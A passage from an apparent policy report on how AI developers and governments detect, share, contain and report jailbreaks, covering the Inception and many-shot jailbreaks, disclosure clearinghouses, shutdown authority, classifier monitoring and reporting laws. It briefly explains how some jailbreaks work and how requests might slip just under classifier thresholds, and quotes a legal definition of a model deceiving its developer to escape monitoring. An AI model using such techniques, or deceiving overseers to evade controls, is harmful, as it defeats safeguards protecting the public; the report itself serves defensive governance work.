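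The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). Its executive director told a committee of the US Congress that all six members had joined (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those related to biological and other weapons. Members share the information privately, which suits working jailbreaks because a developer can test its own model against them before they become public.

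The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services in 2025, and three of them, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, come from companies outside the Forum. A warning sent only through the Forum would have missed those companies. Extending the exchange to every developer would reach them but make leaks more likely, and US companies may be reluctant to send a working cyber jailbreak to a Chinese competitor.

Legal uncertainty may also discourage sharing. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted members to share a few important findings instead of a large volume of technical information, which is sensible because minor jailbreaks are common.

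Meserole's testimony doesn't report how often members use the channel or whether a warning has led to a fix, and outsiders currently can't judge how much the agreement helps. The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks shared each year and how many recipients changed their safeguards as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for figures of this kind.

### FLARE-AI and a clearinghouse

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool from researchers at MIT, Stanford and four other universities, lets independent finders report flaws to CERT/CC, whose process no developer controls. Finders don't need contacts at each company, and CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit prevents a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

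CERT/CC can't make anyone fix a jailbreak, or even respond publicly, as the Inception case showed. FLARE-AI, which is still at an early stage, makes reports easier to send and so might add to the workload of CERT/CC's staff.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year from finders whose identities it had checked. It would grade the reports against a common standard with help from outside specialists, then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers would pay finders a reward, and finders could take public credit once the embargo ended.

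Notifying every affected company at once would correct one of the clearest faults in the Inception case, where X had about a month less warning than OpenAI. A shared standard would also stop two companies from rating the same jailbreak very differently, though someone would first need to test whether raters using a scale like CJS agree.

A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks for every leading model would attract spies and criminals. It would also depend on funding from the companies it grades, so its contracts would have to prevent them from cutting that funding after a bad result. If governments heard about every serious jailbreak immediately, developers might fear another sudden suspension like Fable 5's and prefer private bounties. However, a trusted outside rating could also have helped Anthropic argue its case.

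The clearinghouse's statistics on time to fix would be particularly useful, but they are easy to misreport. Suppose a company receives ten reports, fixes four of them in five days each, and still hasn't fixed the other six after 90 days. Its average for completed fixes is five days, even though most of the finders are still waiting. The clearinghouse would have to include unresolved cases and decide what counts as fixed, for example by testing the original technique and a set of variants itself.

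## Response plans, limits on access and legal duties to report

A clearinghouse could tell a developer about a jailbreak but couldn't force it to act. The response depends on the company's written plans and, in a few places, on the law. These plans and laws show what companies have promised or must do, but they give little evidence of whether companies could do it within an hour outside working hours. No leading developer appears to have published the results of a drill.

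### From blocking one user to withdrawing the model

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list ways to restrict a released model. The models they had in mind are long outdated, but the list still covers most of what a developer of a hosted model can do. The last column of the table below shows how the list applies to a jailbreak that anyone can copy.

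| What the developer restricts | Examples | Effect on a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved users | Blocking misses new copiers, while an approved list works if it already exists |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Slows long attacks, but does little if one answer is enough |
| Features | Accept only shorter prompts, reset conversations, filter answers | Strong if the technique needs the feature |
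| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Limits what a hijacked agent can do |
| The whole model | Take it off the market, power it off or delete it | Stops the jailbreak and all harmless work |

A developer can combine these measures. For example, it might let approved customers keep full access but stop everyone else from running the model as an agent.

The best response depends on how the jailbreak works. Many-shot jailbreaking needs a very long prompt, so a developer could weaken it within minutes by limiting prompt length, but this would also break any customer's software that sends long documents. A daily cap on the number of prompts suits attacks that take many steps. If an attack needs 500 prompts and the cap is 20 a day per account, it takes 25 days instead of perhaps an afternoon. An attacker with ten accounts could still finish in two and a half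 days, so a cap works best with checks on who is opening accounts.

### The cost of withdrawing a model

A model is easiest to withdraw soon after its release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that little other software depended on either model by then. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses built on them.

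Withdrawing a model can break customers' applications, which in some industries could cause deaths or large financial losses. Customers may also switch permanently to a competitor, so a careful developer can lose business to a less careful one. If the developer's contracts guarantee minimum uptime, it may also owe compensation, which gives it a reason to restore the model too early. *Deployment corrections* suggests copying the shipping industry's mutual insurance clubs, so that developers share the losses when one of them has to withdraw a model. But insured developers might take more risks with releases, so the club would need strict membership rules.

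A fallback makes an interruption less disruptive for customers. It could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one wherever an interruption could be dangerous. They also want developers to contact those customers first and to exclude emergencies from any uptime guarantee. An older model may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so a developer should test the technique on the fallback before moving everyone to it. Even when a contract requires a fallback, some customers will fail to build one.

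With a staged release, fewer people depend on the model when the first serious jailbreak appears. A developer can also restore access in stages. When the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Selling a model through other companies makes an emergency harder to handle because every partner that hosts it also has to apply the restriction, so contracts with those partners should require this in advance.

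A developer that verifies users beforehand can keep the model running for hospitals or security teams while shutting out everyone else. Anthropic couldn't do this for Fable 5 in June because it had no quick way to check nationality. Verification reduces users' privacy and excludes people who can't or won't prove who they are. It also gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. In one hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, a company decides not to keep its approved customers online because attackers could break into their accounts.

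### Who may order a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a response plan state who can order each restriction. In another of their hypothetical cases, a model starts behaving dangerously overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the night team shuts it down at about 5 a.m., because the plan allows this without further permission. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

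They also suggest automatic triggers. In the same case, the system restricts access when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. That trigger makes sense for a model that malfunctions but is a poor one for a jailbreak. An attacker who got a forbidden answer has no reason to complain, and a group of pranksters could shut the service down by complaining about ordinary answers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company handles incidents. OpenAI detects possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. After the investigation, OpenAI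 works on longer-term solutions and may hold a review. It also checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

This sequence is sensible, but OpenAI leaves out the details that matter most in the first hour. The framework doesn't mention drills, set any deadline beyond the legal ones or name anyone who may order a shutdown. The internal plan may cover all of these, but OpenAI hasn't published it with the framework. Keeping the exact triggers secret is reasonable, since attackers could try to stay just below them. They would probably benefit less from knowing which executive is in charge or how often the company rehearses.

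| Document | Who may order a shutdown | Deadlines | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deployment corrections* | The plan should name them | Set by each developer | Training for likely or severe events |
| OpenAI's framework | Not stated | Only those in the law | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's June 2026 promises | Not stated | Starts mitigations immediately, for the most severe jailbreaks | Not mentioned |
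| Microsoft's guidance | An incident commander with clear authority | Reduce harm within an hour, widen the measures over the next 24 | Rehearsal of new scenarios |

Anthropic promises to act immediately only after it has confirmed the severity, and it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Still, this promise is more specific than what the company offered before. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for severe jailbreaks but said little about them.

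The companies' safety policies concentrate on decisions before a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit METR, compares twelve of them, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting a deployment. These conditions mainly concern a model that becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. A company could follow them and still have nobody on duty with the authority to switch off a model already in use.

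### What to watch for

These powers help only if someone notices the exploit. Microsoft recommends monitoring for odd answers, a rise in complaints, unexpected behaviour after an update and shifts in the confidence scores of safety classifiers. The scores could give the earliest warning. If a new technique makes harmful requests look slightly less suspicious, many may score just below the blocking threshold and so not appear in a count of blocked requests.

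O'Brien and colleagues add public sources, such as social media and hacker forums, and regular tests of the released model. They also warn about alert fatigue, where staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms. Testers authorized to attack the system will trigger some alerts, so the people on duty need to know which accounts they use.

Microsoft wants someone in command who can weigh the experts' advice, and says this person needn't be the best engineer. Staff should feel free to raise an alarm early, because a needless escalation usually does much less harm than a late one. That reasoning is right for waking a colleague, but less clearly right for withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people can use. This is a reason to let many employees call the response team but only a few trigger a full shutdown.

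A developer also has to decide before an incident how much of its users' activity to record. Keeping few logs protects privacy but makes it harder for the company to discover harm that it is legally required to report.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026.

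| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The relevant authorities |

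Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start earlier than California's reporting period appears to. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

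The EU code asks for more detailed reports, which must include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and outside parties a way to report them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission wants companies to keep relevant information in advance because it is easily lost.

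The state laws also give some legal force to companies' own plans. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. Unfortunately, this rewards vagueness, because a promise to handle severe jailbreaks "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to contain them within an hour.

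### Whether a harmless jailbreak must be reported

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a leading hosted model and there is no sign that anyone has used it to cause harm, the developer probably doesn't have to report it as an incident under any of the three sets of rules.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

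- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

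Only the first three require actual harm. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user does the deceiving. New York uses the same definition.

Even a harmful jailbreak might not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a jailbroken model step by step to cause $2 billion of damage to a payment network, the developer could argue that the criminal was supervising it. That argument would be much weaker if the criminal had given an agent a target and left it running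 overnight. A regulator may read the definition more broadly, but it is odd that the same damage could fall inside or outside it depending on how closely the attacker supervised the model.

The law is stricter than the severity scales in one respect. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. That argument was central to Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, and the availability of the same answer from a rival's chatbot lowers a jailbreak's score on CJS.

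Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tells customers its safeguards are working, while knowing that a weapons jailbreak gets past them, could break that rule even if it doesn't have to report the jailbreak.

An earlier version of New York's bill contained a wider duty to report. According to the National Law Review, it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would plausibly have met that test before anyone was hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, brought key definitions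 into line with California's.

The EU comes closest to requiring a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a reportable incident in which a model has caused, or is reasonably suspected of having caused, serious disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer may therefore have to report without proof, but only after something has gone wrong. A separate duty to update an earlier report may apply sooner. Before a model goes on the market, signatories to the code of practice give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it will update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". If a developer accepted the risks because nobody could easily get weapons help from the model, a public jailbreak that provides such help seems to undermine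 that basis.

OpenAI's examples, however, are a material change in the model's abilities, a new use that increases the risk, and a serious incident. They don't mention jailbreaks. OpenAI also reviews the reports for its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed. A jailbreak weakens a model's safeguards without changing its abilities, so this review could miss it.

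Under the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, stealing a model's weights or losing control of the model counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers for a critical incident require no harm. An ordinary jailbreak by a user doesn't clearly fit any of those three, so the bill may not cover one that causes no harm.

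A good reason not to require a report of every jailbreak is that most are minor and a state office would learn little from them. A narrower rule could give developers 72 hours, as New York does, to report confirmed universal jailbreaks that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Officials would then hear about the dangerous cases while there was still time to prepare. Developers would have to judge which jailbreaks qualify, and after Fable 5 some might fear that an honest report would get their model suspended. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that wouldn't protect a company from an export order.

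Starting in 2027, California's emergency office will publish annual anonymised figures on the incidents it reviews, and New York's will do the same from 2028. Because the definitions are so narrow, the first reports may contain few incidents or none. Such low counts would be almost no guide to how many serious jailbreaks there were.

### The federal clearinghouse

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with the National Security Agency and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws in ordinary software, confirm the flaws and help distribute patches. Despite its name, it is very different from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper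 and Gleave propose, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse could still help after a jailbreak. If the jailbreak lets the public use a model to find flaws in widely used software, the clearinghouse could arrange for the most important flaws to be patched first. This would protect possible victims even if the developer needed weeks to fix the model.

The same order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against Fable 5, so developers can't assume the government will intervene only through a voluntary scheme.

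After that episode, Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse and to show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Its promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks goes further than the state laws because it doesn't depend on harm. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant" and says only that it will act quickly, without giving a specific deadline. It could make the promise more reliable by adding a definition and a deadline to the framework that state law requires it to follow. Anthropic says it wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, which would also remove the disadvantage of being the only company to report.

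### A standing federal process

CNAS proposes a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. When a new jailbreak appeared, they would receive the report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test other companies' models and rate the severity. They would then share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

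In June, this would have given officials a place to send Amazon's report and people whose job was to test it. CNAS acknowledges that officials would still have to make the decision themselves. A government already worried about Chinese access to Anthropic's models might have suspended Fable 5 anyway.

The power to authorise disclosure needs more thought, because CNAS doesn't say whether an independent researcher would need permission to publish, or what would happen if officials never gave it. The National Security Agency also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful technique secret. CERT/CC's fixed time limit avoids this problem in software, and a similar limit could apply to a general description of the jailbreak without the prompts.

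CNAS sets no deadlines for the process either. In June, about a day passed between the call from Amazon's chief executive and the export order. Carefully testing many models and variants could easily take longer, so the two bodies would need to produce a rough first rating within hours and correct it as results came in.
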